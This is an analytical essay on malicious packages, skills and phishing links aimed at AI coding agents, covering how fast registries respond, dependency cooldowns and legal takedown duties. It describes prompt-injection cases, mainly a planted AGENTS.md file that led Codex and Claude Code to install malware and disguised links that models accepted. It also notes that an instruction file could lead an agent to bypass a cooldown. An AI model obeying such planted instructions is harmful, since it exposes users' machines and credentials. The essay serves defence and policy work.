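*MalURLBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether twelve language models would accept links to malicious websites. The researchers took real addresses from public lists of phishing and malware sites and disguised them, some by adding a reassuring phrase after the domain name and others by putting a well-known name such as google.com in front of it. Each link came with a short message recommending it, for example as the official page for tracking a parcel. Although the instructions warned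 the models to watch for attacks, the models accepted between 32.9% and 99.9% of the links.

These figures probably overstate the danger for current agents. The models tested are old, ranging from GPT-3.5 Turbo to DeepSeek-V3.1. When a set of disguises worked on a model no more than 10% of the time, Kong and colleagues used another model to rewrite the disguises until they worked better. The 32.9% figure is for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which the disguises fooled about 14% of the time on average before the rewriting. The test included no people, so it can't show whether agents are easier to fool than people.

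Kong and colleagues also trained a small model on 280 examples to check links before the agent opens them. The training cut the share of malicious links the model accepted by 81 percentage points. A small model that checks links first can therefore protect an agent that would otherwise open malicious ones, at least against disguises like these.

Coding agents also look for a file of standing instructions, often called AGENTS.md, in the folder where they start. In October 2026, Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* described such a file in a customer's Downloads folder. It looked like ordinary engineering notes but contained an instruction to install function-color, a malicious npm package. Forever's software blocked the install before any code ran.

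Forever then ran the same file on an isolated machine, where OpenAI's coding agent Codex fetched and ran the malware. According to *AGENTS.md in Downloads hijacks Codex and Claude Code*, Codex ran the attacker's command in over 90% of attempts. Rulestack's *A web page can drop AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md into ~/Downloads* puts the figure for Claude Code at about half. Forever showed that a web page can save such a file without a click, but it doesn't know how the customer's file arrived. Forever sells protection against such attacks, and the only live case it describes ended without an infection.

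Faster handling of reports would not have helped that customer, because the campaign behind function-color had gone unnoticed for about two years. Removing the package from npm does help now, since any other copy of the file that requests it will fail.

A third habit is letting the package manager choose the version when it can. Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026), in *YUL*, gave 60 programming tasks to two coding agents, one running on Claude Opus 5.5 and the other on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and recorded which package versions they chose. In all 61 valid runs with npm or PyPI packages, the agent's choice allowed the newest release, because commands such as "npm install" look it up by default. Where no such command existed, the agents relied on memory. For GitHub Actions, the reusable steps in automated builds, they chose an outdated version every time.

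Sharma and colleagues treat outdated versions as the danger because they may have known security holes. Their tool, YUL, rejects an outdated version and directs the agent to the latest one. Without a minimum age for releases, it would direct an agent to a malicious release that was ten minutes old. YUL also rejects packages that don't exist, which catches an invented name only until an attacker registers it.

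Agents could read code before installing it, but this is unreliable. Semgrep's *Your Window of Exposure is the Attacker's Window of Opportunity* (2026) reports that Claude recognised deliberately scrambled malware in three out of three attempts, but in another three it always called a worm safe when the worm's code had been minified (compressed into a form that is hard to read). These are tiny samples, and newer models may do better.

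None of this evidence shows how much sooner agents reach a malicious item than people do. PyPI's figures for LiteLLM and the other download counts in this section don't separate agents from people or build servers. AIR's figure of 26,000 is a count of agents, but the firm had advertised its test skill and had no human group for comparison. The effect of agents on response times therefore has to be calculated.

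### Counting exposure

An item's exposure is the number of times somebody's machine runs it before it becomes unavailable:

exposure = fetch rate × time available × share of fetches that run it

If the fetch rate changes, the first two terms become a sum of the fetches in each minute.

LiteLLM's malicious versions were downloaded 119,000 times, or about 780 times a minute. If downloads came at an even rate, slightly more than half came before the first report, and halving the time taken to handle it would have prevented about 28,000 downloads, or 24% of the total.

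Download counts overstate the number of victims because they include mirrors, scanners and build servers, and one build server may fetch the same version a hundred times. Many of the later downloads went to machines that already had the malware, so probably more than half of the victims came before the first report, and early detection matters more than the 50–50 split suggests.

How often a fetched item runs depends on the installer as well as the attacker. Of 219 malicious packages that a detection tool found on PyPI in 2024, 94.4% attacked during installation (*Cutting the Gordian Knot*, 2026). On npm, a smaller share of fetched items should run now that the installer blocks installation scripts by default. GitHub announced this change in *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026), and Trent's *npm, PyPI, and Registry Changes You Should Actually Use in 2026* (2026) dates the release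 to 8 July. But a coding agent often runs the project straight after installing a package, which would start any malware that waits for the package to load.

Agents can raise both the fetch rate and the share that run the item. Turning the formula around gives the time available for a response:

time available = tolerated runs ÷ (fetch rate × share that run it)

If agents double the rate at which a malicious release is downloaded, a platform has half as long to respond before the same harm is done. PyPI estimated that 40–50% of LiteLLM installs were unpinned. If agents that always take the newest release raised that share to 90%, the time available to respond would fall by about half.

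### Targets for four kinds of item

The targets below are calculated from assumptions. The tolerated harm is 100 infected machines per item, which is a judgment. The calculations also assume that one download in ten puts the malware on a new machine and runs it, a share nobody has measured.

**A new, obscure listing.** The 219 PyPI packages were downloaded 39,420 times in three months, an average of 180 each. LiteLLM's malicious versions were downloaded that many times every 14 seconds. If all 180 downloads came in a package's first three days, it would have 60 downloads and infect 6 machines a day. At that rate, it would take 17 days to reach 100 machines. If agents increased the rate tenfold, it would take 40 hours. Removal within a day of upload would meet the target in both cases.

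Faster removal still helps here because new malicious packages arrive every day. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* counts about 18 newly catalogued on npm each day. If each infected 6 machines a day, every extra day the average takedown takes would add 108 infections for each day's uploads. An obscure listing can also become prominent, as the fake Paperclip skills did when they reached the trending list on skills.sh. A marketplace could require human review before a listing can trend.

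**An update to a popular package.** At 780 downloads a minute, LiteLLM's malicious versions would have infected 100 machines in 77 seconds if one download in ten infected a new machine, and in 13 minutes if only one in a hundred did. The fastest removal from PyPI or npm with a known timeline, that of keyv 6.0.0, took about 100 minutes. Only a check or delay before the update becomes available can keep infections below 100. After release, handling the update 30 minutes sooner would still spare about 2,300 machines at the one-in-ten rate.

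**A self-spreading worm.** On 4 August 2026, the worm in the keyv attack reached 433 other packages in 220 minutes. If it grew at a steady percentage rate, it doubled about every 25 minutes. A registry that blocked the stolen accounts and all matching uploads within 15 minutes would have limited its growth to 50%, compared with 28-fold growth after two hours. The real growth was probably less even, since one stolen account can release hundreds of infected packages at once. Removing versions one at a time can't keep up, because by the T / (T + R) formula an attacker who republishes in seconds almost always has a malicious version available.

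**A phishing page that an agent opens.** An agent can type in a password seconds after opening a page, so what matters is whether the page is on a blocklist when the agent arrives. If visits are evenly spread over the page's lifetime, the share that the blocklist stops is:

share stopped = 1 − (time until listing ÷ lifetime)

The median page in Lee and colleagues' study lasted 5.46 hours after the first report. A blocklist that took 55 minutes to add the page would stop 83% of the visits in that period, and one that took 2 hours and 58 minutes would stop 46%. Adding it within 15 minutes would stop 95%. Takedown itself matters most for long-lived pages that an agent can reach through an old link.

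| Item | Main assumption | Target |
|---|---|---|
| New, obscure package or skill | 6 to 60 infected machines a day | Removal within a day of upload |
| Update to a package as popular as LiteLLM | 78 infected machines a minute | Check before release, then removal within minutes |
| Worm | Infected packages double every 25 minutes | Block accounts and matching uploads within 15 minutes |
| Phishing page | Agents' visits evenly spread over 5.5 hours | Blocklist entry within 15 minutes of the first report |

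A hold on popular updates would have to last long enough for somebody to examine them. The first alert came after about 4 minutes for keyv, 79 minutes for LiteLLM and 105 minutes for telnyx. The slowest known case is Nx, a set of build tools that attackers poisoned in August 2025. According to *Dependency cooldowns*, the malicious versions came out at 22:32 UTC, and npm heard of them at 02:44 and removed them within an hour. A six-hour hold would have covered all four alerts, but only if the people who raised them had not needed to install the packages.

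### How a cooldown works

A cooldown makes the user's installer wait before accepting new releases. The installer checks the release dates that the registry records and picks the newest version that is old enough, usually for indirect dependencies as well. This doesn't depend on the agent's judgment, because its install command goes through the same filter.

Nesbitt (2026), in *package managers need to cool down*, traces how quickly dependency cooldowns spread. The JavaScript installers pnpm and Yarn added them in September 2025, Bun in October and npm in February 2026. Python's uv accepted a rolling wait from December 2025, and pip followed in 2026. Ruby's Bundler added a cooldown in June. Gooding (2026) reported in October, in *Rust 1.100 Will Add Dependency Cooldowns to Cargo*, that Rust's package manager would offer an optional cooldown.

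An option protects only the people who turn it on, so the changed defaults matter more.

| Tool | What waits | Default wait |
|---|---|---|
| Visual Studio Code | Automatic extension updates, except from trusted publishers | 2 hours |
| pnpm 11 | New versions of JavaScript packages | 1 day |
| Dependabot | Proposals for routine updates | 3 days |
| Renovate, "best practices" settings | Proposals for npm updates | 3 days |
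| Snyk | Automatic upgrade proposals | 21 days, not adjustable |

pnpm made its one-day wait the default in April 2026. GitHub's *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* (2026) announced the three-day wait on 14 July. A year earlier GitHub had offered it as an option, partly to cut down on update notices, as Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues (2026), in *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects*, point out.

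Some of these waits can let new releases through. pnpm's default wait is "loose", so it installs a younger version if no version that fits the request is old enough. A fake package first uploaded an hour ago has no older version, so an agent that asks for it gets it. Santos-Grueiro (2026) found in *A Difference Without a Distinction* that the wait becomes strict when a user sets it explicitly, even to the default of one day. Nesbitt's *Package Manager Trends* (2026) reports that an old copy of pnpm silently ignored the setting during one attack. Dependabot's wait for GitHub Actions counts from the date of the underlying code change, so a version prepared 100 days ago and released yesterday passes immediately.

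An agent can also switch the wait off. PyPI documents a command-line setting that skips the cooldown for one install. This is useful for urgent fixes, but a malicious instruction file could lead an agent to use it. A company can avoid this by enforcing the wait on its own network. *Nothing Installs at Our Company Until It's a Week Old* (Jurković, 2026) describes a proxy server between a company and the public registries that refuses npm and PyPI releases less than seven days old. The proxy refused 71 downloads in its first twelve days, and the ones Jurković checked were ordinary releases.

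### How many attacks a cooldown would have stopped

The best data come from Santos-Grueiro, who reconstructed 12 attacks from 2018 to 2026 that used stolen credentials to publish malicious versions of existing packages. The 41 malicious releases stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours. A strict one-day wait before accepting new releases would have kept out 36 of them (88%), and a seven-day wait 40 (98%). The removal time of the remaining release is unknown.

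Attacks that people write about are probably easier to catch than most, so Santos-Grueiro also examined every npm malware advisory since April 2023 that concerned an established package, covering 4,229 malicious versions. Of these, 76% had a public advisory within a day, 83% within seven days and 90% within thirty. An advisory usually follows the removal, so these figures probably understate how many attacks a cooldown would have stopped. A one-day cooldown would have stopped roughly 76–88% of these attacks, and six more days would have added only 7 to 10 percentage points.

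Other reviews had similar but less precise results. According to Nesbitt, the developer William Woodruff found that eight of ten attacks lasted less than a week. GitHub reviewed 21 incidents and concluded that a waiting period could have filtered out most of the short-lived ones.

A waiting period does not stop malware that stays hidden longer than the wait, such as function-color. It also works badly for skills that fetch their instructions from elsewhere. AIR changed the page behind its test skill only after many people had installed the skill, so a week's wait would have expired before the attack began. The attack SafeDep demonstrated, in which a skill's script used an unpinned package, is easier to stop. Li and colleagues note that pinning the package's version would prevent it with almost no effort from the skill's author.

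### If everybody waits

*Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* argues that a cooldown, a waiting period before installing a new release, works because other people don't have one. They install a malicious release and get hacked, people notice the attack, and the registry removes the package before the cautious users' wait ends. If everybody waited, there would be no early victims to reveal the attack.

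The strength of this argument depends on who found the recent attacks. Elastic's monitoring caught the keyv attack within about four minutes, and StepSecurity's was about as fast. Such systems can examine a package before it has any victims. Reports from PyPI's trusted reporters, many of whom scan new packages, triggered the telnyx quarantine. Reporters also caught the Paperclip campaign's two malicious PyPI packages within two hours, before many people could have installed them.

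LiteLLM is better evidence for the objection. PyPI credits 13 reports from concerned users with speeding up its response, and some of those users may have been victims. The published account omits who sent the first report and how they noticed the problem. Datadog, which makes a scanner, warns that scanners find malware only if they have a rule for the signs the attacker leaves. A new technique could therefore get past them until it harmed someone.

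If only victims could detect an attack and everyone waited three days before installing new releases, the first infections would come on the third day. If the alarm followed 79 minutes later, as it did for LiteLLM, the harm would be about the same as without a cooldown. Universal waiting is therefore no worse for attacks that scanners miss, and much better for those they catch. In practice, people wait anywhere from no time to 21 days, so there will be early victims for a long time. Registries could rely less on those victims to detect attacks by running new releases of popular packages on isolated test machines and checking whether anything steals the fake passwords stored there.

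### Waiting for an urgent fix

A stronger objection is that the newest release may close a security hole. PHP, a language that runs a large share of the world's websites, received emergency fixes for two critical flaws on 21 October 2026, and by the 26th attacks had succeeded against a researcher's decoy servers, according to SC Media UK. A three-day wait would have ended in time, but a seven-day wait would not. Few servers get PHP from a registry such as npm, so the cooldowns above would seldom have applied, but the same could happen to a popular package.

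Most update tools therefore exempt security fixes from the cooldown. Dependabot and Renovate skip the wait for these fixes, and Hex, the package manager for Elixir, lifts it if the installed version has a published security advisory. Without such an exemption, as *dependency cooldown considered harmful* explains, a project can get stuck when an automatic check fails the build because a package has a known vulnerability, while the cooldown hides the version that fixes it.

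The exception depends on an advisory, so it doesn't help when maintainers release a fix quietly and explain it later. It can also let an attack through if the tool takes the newest version, because an attacker could publish a malicious version just after a genuine advisory and have it pass as the fix. Limiting the exception to the version named in the advisory would prevent this.

Sharma and colleagues cite research in which systems with outdated dependencies were four times as likely to have security problems. That is a good reason to fix agents' habit of using versions from memory, such as version 4 of a GitHub Action whose latest release was 7.0.1, but a weak argument against a three-day wait, which leaves a project only three days behind. An agent could stay current and still observe the wait by taking the newest release that is at least three days old, or the named fix if there is one.

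### What a wrongful removal costs

Faster responses leave less time to check whether a report is true. People interviewed by Hutchings and colleagues described some legitimate websites being taken down by accident and some requests meant to harm competitors. On a package registry, a wrongful removal also breaks the software builds that need the package.

An automatic rule can block legitimate releases on a large scale without anybody meaning harm. pnpm has an optional rule that refuses a release if it has weaker proof of origin than an earlier release of the same package, which is a reasonable sign of a stolen account. Santos-Grueiro found that the rule blocked the latest version of 16 of the 1,000 most popular npm packages. A single release, semver 6.3.1, caused 14 of those failures. The rule reported it as a possible takeover, but it was a security fix that a maintainer had published by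 hand for an older version of a package with a billion downloads a week.

Human review prevents such mistakes but takes time that registries don't have. *One Detector Fits All* (2025) cites interviews with PyPI's maintainers, who set aside about 20 minutes a week for false alarms and spend about a minute on each. PyPI gets 700 to 800 new projects a day, or about 5,250 a week. A scanner that checked each new project once could raise a false alarm on at most 0.4% of them before it used up the 20 minutes. Scanning updates to existing projects would lower that limit.

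A rough calculation shows when quarantining a popular package is worthwhile before anybody has confirmed the report. Let p be the probability that the report is right. A quarantine of the whole project, as on PyPI, makes every install fail, at a cost c each. If the report is right, it also prevents infections, at a cost h each. With u as the share of installs that take the newest version and s as the share of those that cause an infection, quarantine is worthwhile if:

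p > c ÷ (u × s × h)

The formula leaves out the package's popularity because popularity raises the harm from the malware and the quarantine equally. For LiteLLM, u is about 0.45, and s is 0.1, as assumed earlier. If an infection does 1,000 times as much harm as a failed install, a registry should quarantine when the report has more than a 2% chance of being right. If it does 100 times as much harm, the threshold is 22%. The lower threshold seems more realistic because an infection can mean replacing every password and key on a machine, while a failed install often means trying again later.

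Blocking only the suspicious version would cause even less disruption. Installers would use the previous version, and installation would fail only for projects that require exactly the new one. A mistaken block would then do little enough harm that a registry could act on a single credible alert. This works for updates like LiteLLM's and keyv's, but a new package has no earlier version to install.

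The formula supports fast quarantine but not fast deletion. A quarantine does harm only while it lasts, but a mistaken deletion is hard to undo. Deleting a quarantined package also adds no protection, because nobody can install it. A registry can therefore quarantine a package within minutes on incomplete evidence and take days to decide whether to delete it.

Automatic quarantine lets a rival or a prankster stop other people's builds with false reports. PyPI makes this harder by giving more weight to trusted reporters, and a registry could also give less weight to anyone whose reports turn out to be wrong. It could let automatic quarantines of established packages expire after a few hours unless a person confirms them. That would limit the damage from a false report, but someone would need to be on duty to confirm the real ones. At PyPI in 2024, the longest wait for an administrator was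 about 100 hours, over a holiday weekend, and a quarantine that expired during that wait would have made the malware available again.

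## Who should be obliged to act, and how fast

Most of the platforms that agents install from decide for themselves how fast to act. PyPI answers most malware reports within hours, though it has no deadline, while OpenClaw promised response times for ClawHub that no outsider can enforce. A law, contract or standard could place a duty to act on any of eight parties, which differ in what they can see and what they would lose by acting quickly.

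### Eight candidates

| Party | What it can see | What it can stop | What speed would cost it | Does it bear the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher | Its own releases | Its own package, if it still controls the account | Little | An honest one loses reputation, an attacker nothing |
| Package registry | Every upload, account and download | New installs everywhere | Staff at all hours, and broken builds after mistakes | Hardly |
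| Tool marketplace | Its listings, scans and reports | Its listing, and the files if it stores them | The same, with harder judgements | Hardly |
| Mirror or second catalogue | Its copies | Its copies | Little, if it follows the source automatically | Hardly |
| Agent developer | What its program installs and runs | Installed copies, if it builds a revocation check | Engineering work, then a list to maintain | Some, through lost customers |
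| Model provider | Text and commands that pass through its model | A known item, for all its users | Little per item, but a mistake reaches everyone | Some, through lost customers |
| Deploying organisation | Its own machines | Its own installs | Later updates | Most of it |
| State | What people report to it | Domains, servers and suspects within its borders | Court time, and months for foreign cases | Indirectly |

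The organisation that runs the agent has the most to lose but usually has the least information. It sees a package name and a version number. The registry also sees the publisher's history, its other uploads and any sudden jump in downloads, but loses almost nothing when a user's passwords leak. Phishing sites come down quickly when a firm they harm requests removal, whereas victims of a malicious skill often don't know they should make a request.

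A duty on the publisher fails in the worst cases, because the publisher of a new malicious package is the attacker, and the maintainer of a hijacked package may have lost access, as keyv's maintainer had on the day of the attack.

Mirrors could easily meet a duty to drop whatever their source has removed, for example by checking the source every hour. That works only if the source also removes all its own copies, and this doesn't always happen. ClawHub's public repository still had the skill bird-js after the listing was gone.

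### The cheapest preventer

A common test in the economics of law puts the duty on whoever can prevent the harm at the lowest cost, regardless of blame. For a poisoned update, that is often the deploying organisation, which can set a one-day cooldown in a few minutes. For a new malicious skill, it is the marketplace, and for copies already installed, it is the agent's developer. But many organisations will never change a default setting, and a registry that acts quickly protects them too.

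Keeping one person on duty at PyPI around the clock would take about five full-time employees, allowing for holidays and illness, and cost roughly $750,000 a year at $150,000 each. If they had cut 30 minutes from the handling of LiteLLM, they would have spared about 2,300 machines, assuming as before that one download in ten infects a new machine. At $1,000 to clean up each machine and replace its passwords and keys, that would save $2.3 million, about three times the cost of the staff. If only one download in a hundred infects a new machine, the saving falls to $230,000, and one such attack a year would not justify the expense.

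The salary and clean-up figures are guesses. The larger problem, whatever the true figures, is that PyPI's users would get the savings while the Python Software Foundation would pay the bill. The foundation had 14 staff and an annual budget of about $5 million in 2025.

### The case for liability

Liability would move some of the users' losses onto the platform, giving it a reason to spend money on preventing them. Lichtman and Posner (2004), in *Holding Internet Service Providers Accountable*, made this argument about internet providers, which US law largely shielded from liability for worms and viruses. Suing the person who wrote a virus rarely works, because victims can seldom find the culprit, who usually could not pay anyway. Internet providers control the gateway through which malicious code enters and re-enters the network. Lichtman and Posner conclude that providers should bear some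 responsibility for stopping the code and helping to identify who wrote it.

In other settings, the law already sometimes holds one party liable for harm that another causes. In a magazine version of the argument, Lichtman (2004) gives the examples of bars whose drunken customers later injure somebody and car owners who lend their cars to drivers who crash. Rustad and Koenig (2005), in *Rebooting Cybertort Law*, proposed a narrower rule that would give providers a limited duty of care to remove or block ongoing wrongs.

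The argument fits a package registry better than it did an internet provider. A provider in 2004 carried traffic it had little reason to inspect, whereas npm stores every package, scans it and decides when people can install it. The attackers are just as hard to sue, because they can publish from throwaway accounts.

In the United States, by contrast, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects hosting companies from liability for most of what their customers put online. StopBadware, a non-profit that campaigned against malicious websites, explained this protection in the Cyberlaw Clinic's *Web Hosting Provider Liability for Malicious Content* (2011). Courts have since narrowed the protection in some kinds of cases.

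### Over-removal and small teams

If a platform is liable for malware it misses but faces no penalty for wrongful removals, it has a reason to remove too much. ClawHub earns little or nothing from any single free skill. If it had to pay for every malicious one it missed, it would be safest deleting everything its scanners flag as suspicious. That would be more than a third of the marketplace, and most of the authors affected could do nothing about it.

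The objection is strongest against strict liability, which makes a platform pay however careful it was. A duty of care is milder, because a platform that responds sensibly to a clear report is not liable. That duty would still need a counterweight, such as a right of appeal with its own deadline.

Some critics doubt that law is necessary at all. A Mercatus Center working paper, summarized in Technology Liberation Front (2012), responds to Lichtman and Posner by arguing that internet providers had already built informal institutions that set security rules, punish violators and provide redress. This describes PyPI and its trusted reporters well. But informal rules need members who deal with each other repeatedly and can punish a careless one, and a new skill marketplace may not depend on any other member. The skill omnicogg stayed on ClawHub for at least six weeks after a security company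 exposed it.

Fining a team as small as PyPI's for a missed deadline would take money from the budget that pays for its response, and a volunteer who faced personal risk might quit. Exempting small organisations would avoid this, but the usual test of size counts staff and turnover, so the exemption would cover PyPI even though much of the world's software depends on it.

### The clocks in existing law

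Five sets of rules put a time on somebody's response to harmful material or to a security failure online.

| Rule | What starts the clock | Time allowed | Who must act | Malicious packages and skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act | A sufficiently precise notice | No fixed time; "timely" | All hosts of users' content | Covered where the item is illegal |
| EU terrorist content regulation | An order from a national authority | 1 hour | Hosts that make users' content public | Not covered |
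| US Take It Down Act | A valid request from the person shown, or a representative | 48 hours | Platforms for users' content | Not covered |
| ICANN's contracts | Actionable evidence of abuse | No fixed time; "promptly" | Domain registrars and operators of generic endings such as .com | Covers only the domains that they use |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | The maker becomes aware of an exploited flaw or severe incident | 24 hours to report | Makers of commercial software and devices | Covers some hijacked packages, but requires no removal |

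All five time limits start after somebody notices a problem, so none would have shortened the three weeks that the malicious Paperclip skills went unnoticed on skills.sh.

The European Union's **Digital Services Act**, *Regulation (EU) 2022/2065* (2022), comes closest to a takedown duty for malicious packages. Every host must let people report illegal content and must decide on reports in a timely and diligent way. A host that receives a precise notice is treated as knowing about the item and can become liable unless it acts "expeditiously". Malware generally counts as illegal content because European criminal law bans distributing it for an attack. A skill like money-radar, which steered financial advice towards its publisher's paid links, is a harder case because the notice would have to explain which consumer law it broke.

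The Act also gives priority to notices from trusted flaggers, which are expert organisations approved by a national regulator. At least once a year, they must publish how many notices they sent, sorted by host, type of content and outcome, according to legalblog.ie's *Online Platforms*. But this part of the Act does not bind firms with fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in turnover or assets. npm must put trusted flaggers' notices first because it is part of Microsoft, but PyPI and probably ClawHub do not have to. PyPI chooses to give similar priority to its own trusted reporters. It might also argue that the Act does not apply to it at all, because the Act covers services normally provided for payment. skills.sh has a different argument, which is that it indexes files that other hosts store.

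Under the EU regulation on terrorist content, a national authority can order a host to remove an item as soon as possible and at most one hour after it receives the order. Small hosts are not exempt, but a host that has never received an order gets 12 hours' warning before the first. A registry would have to obey such an order if somebody uploaded terrorist propaganda as a package.

An official has to examine each item before the one-hour deadline starts, which protects against false complaints but does not work at scale. According to *Report on the Dissemination of Terrorist Content Online* (Pingen, 2024), 23 member states had named their authorities by the end of 2023, and those authorities had issued around 350 orders. That is fewer than 20 a month over the almost 19 months the regulation had applied. GitHub finds hundreds of malicious npm packages a day.

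The US Take It Down Act covers intimate images published without the consent of the person shown. Since 19 May 2026, platforms have had to remove such an image and any known identical copies within 48 hours of a valid request, according to the FTC (2026), the consumer protection agency that enforces the rule. Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026) gives the civil penalty as $53,088 per violation. A skill marketplace might be a covered platform, but the removal duty would apply only to these images.

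The duty to remove identical copies would suit malware well. The worm in the keyv attack put the same large file into more than a thousand package versions, and a rule like this would have required npm to search for other copies of it after the first confirmed report.

**Domain abuse.** Since April 2024, ICANN, the non-profit body that coordinates internet addresses, has contractually required registrars to act promptly to stop or disrupt phishing or malware when they have actionable evidence that one of their domains is serving it. ICANN's *Compliance With DNS Abuse Obligations in the Registrar Accreditation Agreement* does not define "promptly" in hours. It gives an example of a reasonable response in which a registrar suspends a five-day-old domain with a fake bank log-in page within two business days. At that pace, a report that arrives on a Friday evening could wait until Tuesday, by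 which time most phishing pages are gone.

In the example of an honest firm's hacked website, the registrar has three business days and only asks the owner to clean up, since suspending the domain would also cut off the firm's e-mail. ICANN generally considers the registrar best placed to act on a single bad domain, the site's owner or host on a hacked site, and the operator of the domain ending on networks that span many registrars.

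These ICANN contracts apply only to generic domain endings such as .com, so they cover only some attacks on agents. They cover getpaperclipp.com, the address behind the Paperclip campaign, but not stitch-design.ai, which AIR used for its test skill, because .ai is Anguilla's country-code ending.

ICANN also requires registrars to accept reports without a log-in and to send a receipt that names the domain and the date, so the sender can later prove when the registrar's time to act began. The report buttons on ClawHub and PyPI work only for people with accounts.

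The Cyber Resilience Act covers the security of software and devices sold in the EU. Since 11 September 2026, a manufacturer that learns of a severe incident, or of a flaw that attackers are exploiting, must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72. The manufacturer must also tell affected users, where appropriate in a form that other software can read. An incident counts as severe if it has put malicious code into a product, or could do so.

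If the rule had applied in March, Telnyx would probably have had to report the hijacking of its package, because the package connects programs to its paid service. A volunteer project with no commercial side would not have had to report a hijacking. Nobody would report an attacker's own package, and a skill made only of prose may not count as software.

The European Union also dealt with registries explicitly. According to the Act's preamble, hosting software on a package manager does not by itself count as putting it on the market, so a registry is not responsible as a distributor unless it supplies the software commercially. That wording followed protests in 2023, when the Python Software Foundation and other open-source groups warned that the first draft could make them liable for products built with code they gave away.

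The final text created a lighter regime for open-source stewards, organisations that give sustained support to free software that others use commercially. Stewards need a security policy and must cooperate with regulators, but they face no fines. They must report severe incidents only if these affect systems they provide for developing the software. A break-in at PyPI's own servers would qualify. It is less clear whether a stolen publishing token would, because PyPI's systems work as intended when somebody uses a valid token. The article on stewards applies only from December 2027, 15 months after the manufacturers' reporting duty begins.

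The European Commission published more than 80 pages of guidance on the Act in July 2026. The guidance is not binding, but Jones Day expects regulators to rely on it (*EU Cyber Resilience Act*, 2026). According to the independent guide cyberresilienceact.eu, the guidance explains when the steward regime applies.

### What deadlines have done

The best data are on ICANN's flexible duty. The DNS Research Federation, a non-profit, tracked about 10,000 phishing and malware reports a day from September 2024 to May 2025 and checked whether the registrar or the operator of the domain ending had disabled each reported domain. The share disabled within 24 hours rose from 13% to 20%, and the share disabled within seven days rose from 20% to 55%.

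The rise may have causes other than the rule, because the data begin five months after the rule took effect and have no comparison group. However, .top was among the domain endings that improved most, and ICANN had sent its operator a formal breach notice in July 2024, which suggests that enforcement mattered.

The low 24-hour figure makes domain companies look worse than they are. The Federation counts a domain again each day someone reports it, which gives long-lived domains more weight, and it leaves out removals by hosting companies. Registrars also should not disable hacked sites, and Lim and colleagues judged that about a third of phishing domains were hacked. If the mix here was similar, the highest takedown rate that makes sense is about 66%, and the 55% reached within a week is close to that.

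Evidence on fixed deadlines is older and comes from social media. From 2018 until the Digital Services Act replaced it, a German law gave large networks 24 hours to remove manifestly illegal posts after a complaint. In the law's first six months, YouTube removed about 27% of reported items and Twitter about 11%, most of them within a day. Fast decisions therefore seem possible under such a deadline, and the networks did not delete everything that was reported. But nobody outside the companies checked whether the deleted posts were illegal, and there are no comparable figures from before the law.

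In 2020, France's Constitutional Council struck down a similar 24-hour rule before it took effect, reasoning that the short deadline and heavy fines would push platforms to delete lawful posts. That prediction was reasonable but untested. The 24-hour deadline for revoking web certificates did cause trouble, and one customer went to court to stop a revocation.

Research on the one-hour rule has not settled the matter either. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights found, from research and expert interviews, that moderation of terrorist content can disproportionately affect Muslims and Arabic speakers, while far-right content often gets less scrutiny. That finding covers moderation in general, including removals made without an order, so it is not evidence of what the one-hour limit changed. EDRi (2024), a network of digital rights groups, complained that the Commission's report on the regulation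 came more than eight months late.

Takedown errors should be rarer for malware than for speech. A reviewer can often confirm within minutes that a package steals passwords, and a quarantine is easy to reverse. Skills written in prose fall somewhere between malware and speech.

### Proposals for agent platforms

None of the main 2025 and 2026 proposals on agents sets a legal deadline for removing a malicious tool. In December 2025, OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, listed the agent supply chain among its ten main risks for agent applications and recommended an emergency switch that disables a compromised tool everywhere. Li and colleagues' revocation channel for skills would serve the same purpose. Neither proposal is binding, which may be why neither has attracted organised opposition.

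Governments have also preferred voluntary measures. NIST, the US standards agency, asked for comments on securing AI agents in January 2026 and began work on agent standards the next month. Singapore's framework for agentic AI, also published in January, puts much of the responsibility on the organisations that deploy agents, which should limit the tools an agent can reach. This approach suits a bank with a security team but does little for the bookkeeper who installed Invoice Sorter.

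The maintainers of the official MCP Registry take a similar position. In the policy for its 2025 preview, they committed to removing malware but told users to expect little or no moderation, and left further checks to the catalogues that build on the registry. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues instead want a human to review every flagged skill. Honest publishers whose skills were flagged would have to wait for that review.

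The most developed proposal comes from the domain industry. When a registrar confirms that a domain is malicious, it currently has no contractual duty to check the same customer's other domains, so an attacker with a hundred domains may lose only one at a time. In August 2026, a working group of the GNSO, the body that makes ICANN's policy for generic domain endings, proposed requiring that check in its *DNSAM PDP 1 Initial Report* (2026). The registrar would examine domains that share an account, a server or a naming pattern with the malicious one. Hacked domains would not trigger the check, and registrars would not have to share their findings with other registrars.

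Some members of the working group wanted a precise deadline, but most preferred "promptly", arguing that any single limit would be too long for some cases and too short for others. Other members worried about privacy in countries with weak data protection law. The draft still needs approval from the GNSO's council and ICANN's board.

Tool marketplaces could copy this rule almost unchanged. Under it, one confirmed skill from hightower6eu would have led ClawHub to that account's 353 others. The rule would also have applied to aslaep123, some of whose skills remained after the bulk removal.

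### Four designs

| Design | What it does well | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed deadline | Outsiders can tell when a platform is late | It is too slow for popular updates and too harsh on small teams |
| Duty of reasonable speed | It adapts to the danger and the platform's means | Nobody knows in advance what counts as late |
| Published response data | It is cheap and shows where time goes | A platform can choose flattering averages |
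| Shared funding of responders | It pays for people on duty at night | It needs donors, and trust between registries |

A fixed deadline has to be long enough for the slowest acceptable case, so it is nearly useless for the most dangerous one. At 780 downloads a minute, a registry could meet a 24-hour deadline on a package like LiteLLM and still allow 1.1 million downloads after the first report. PyPI actually took 72 minutes. A one-hour deadline would be worth having only for quarantining a suspicious version of a widely used package after a report from a trusted source, and only at registries whose owners can afford staff at all hours. npm meets that condition, but PyPI would need outside money.

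A duty of reasonable speed suits everything else, if somebody enforces it. Between June 2025 and May 2026, an average of 11 of ICANN's phishing compliance cases a month ended with the registrar suspending the domain (ICANN, 2026). Those cases concern registrars that may have broken the rules, so there should be far fewer of them than abuse reports. Even so, 11 a month puts very little pressure on an industry that receives thousands of reports a day.

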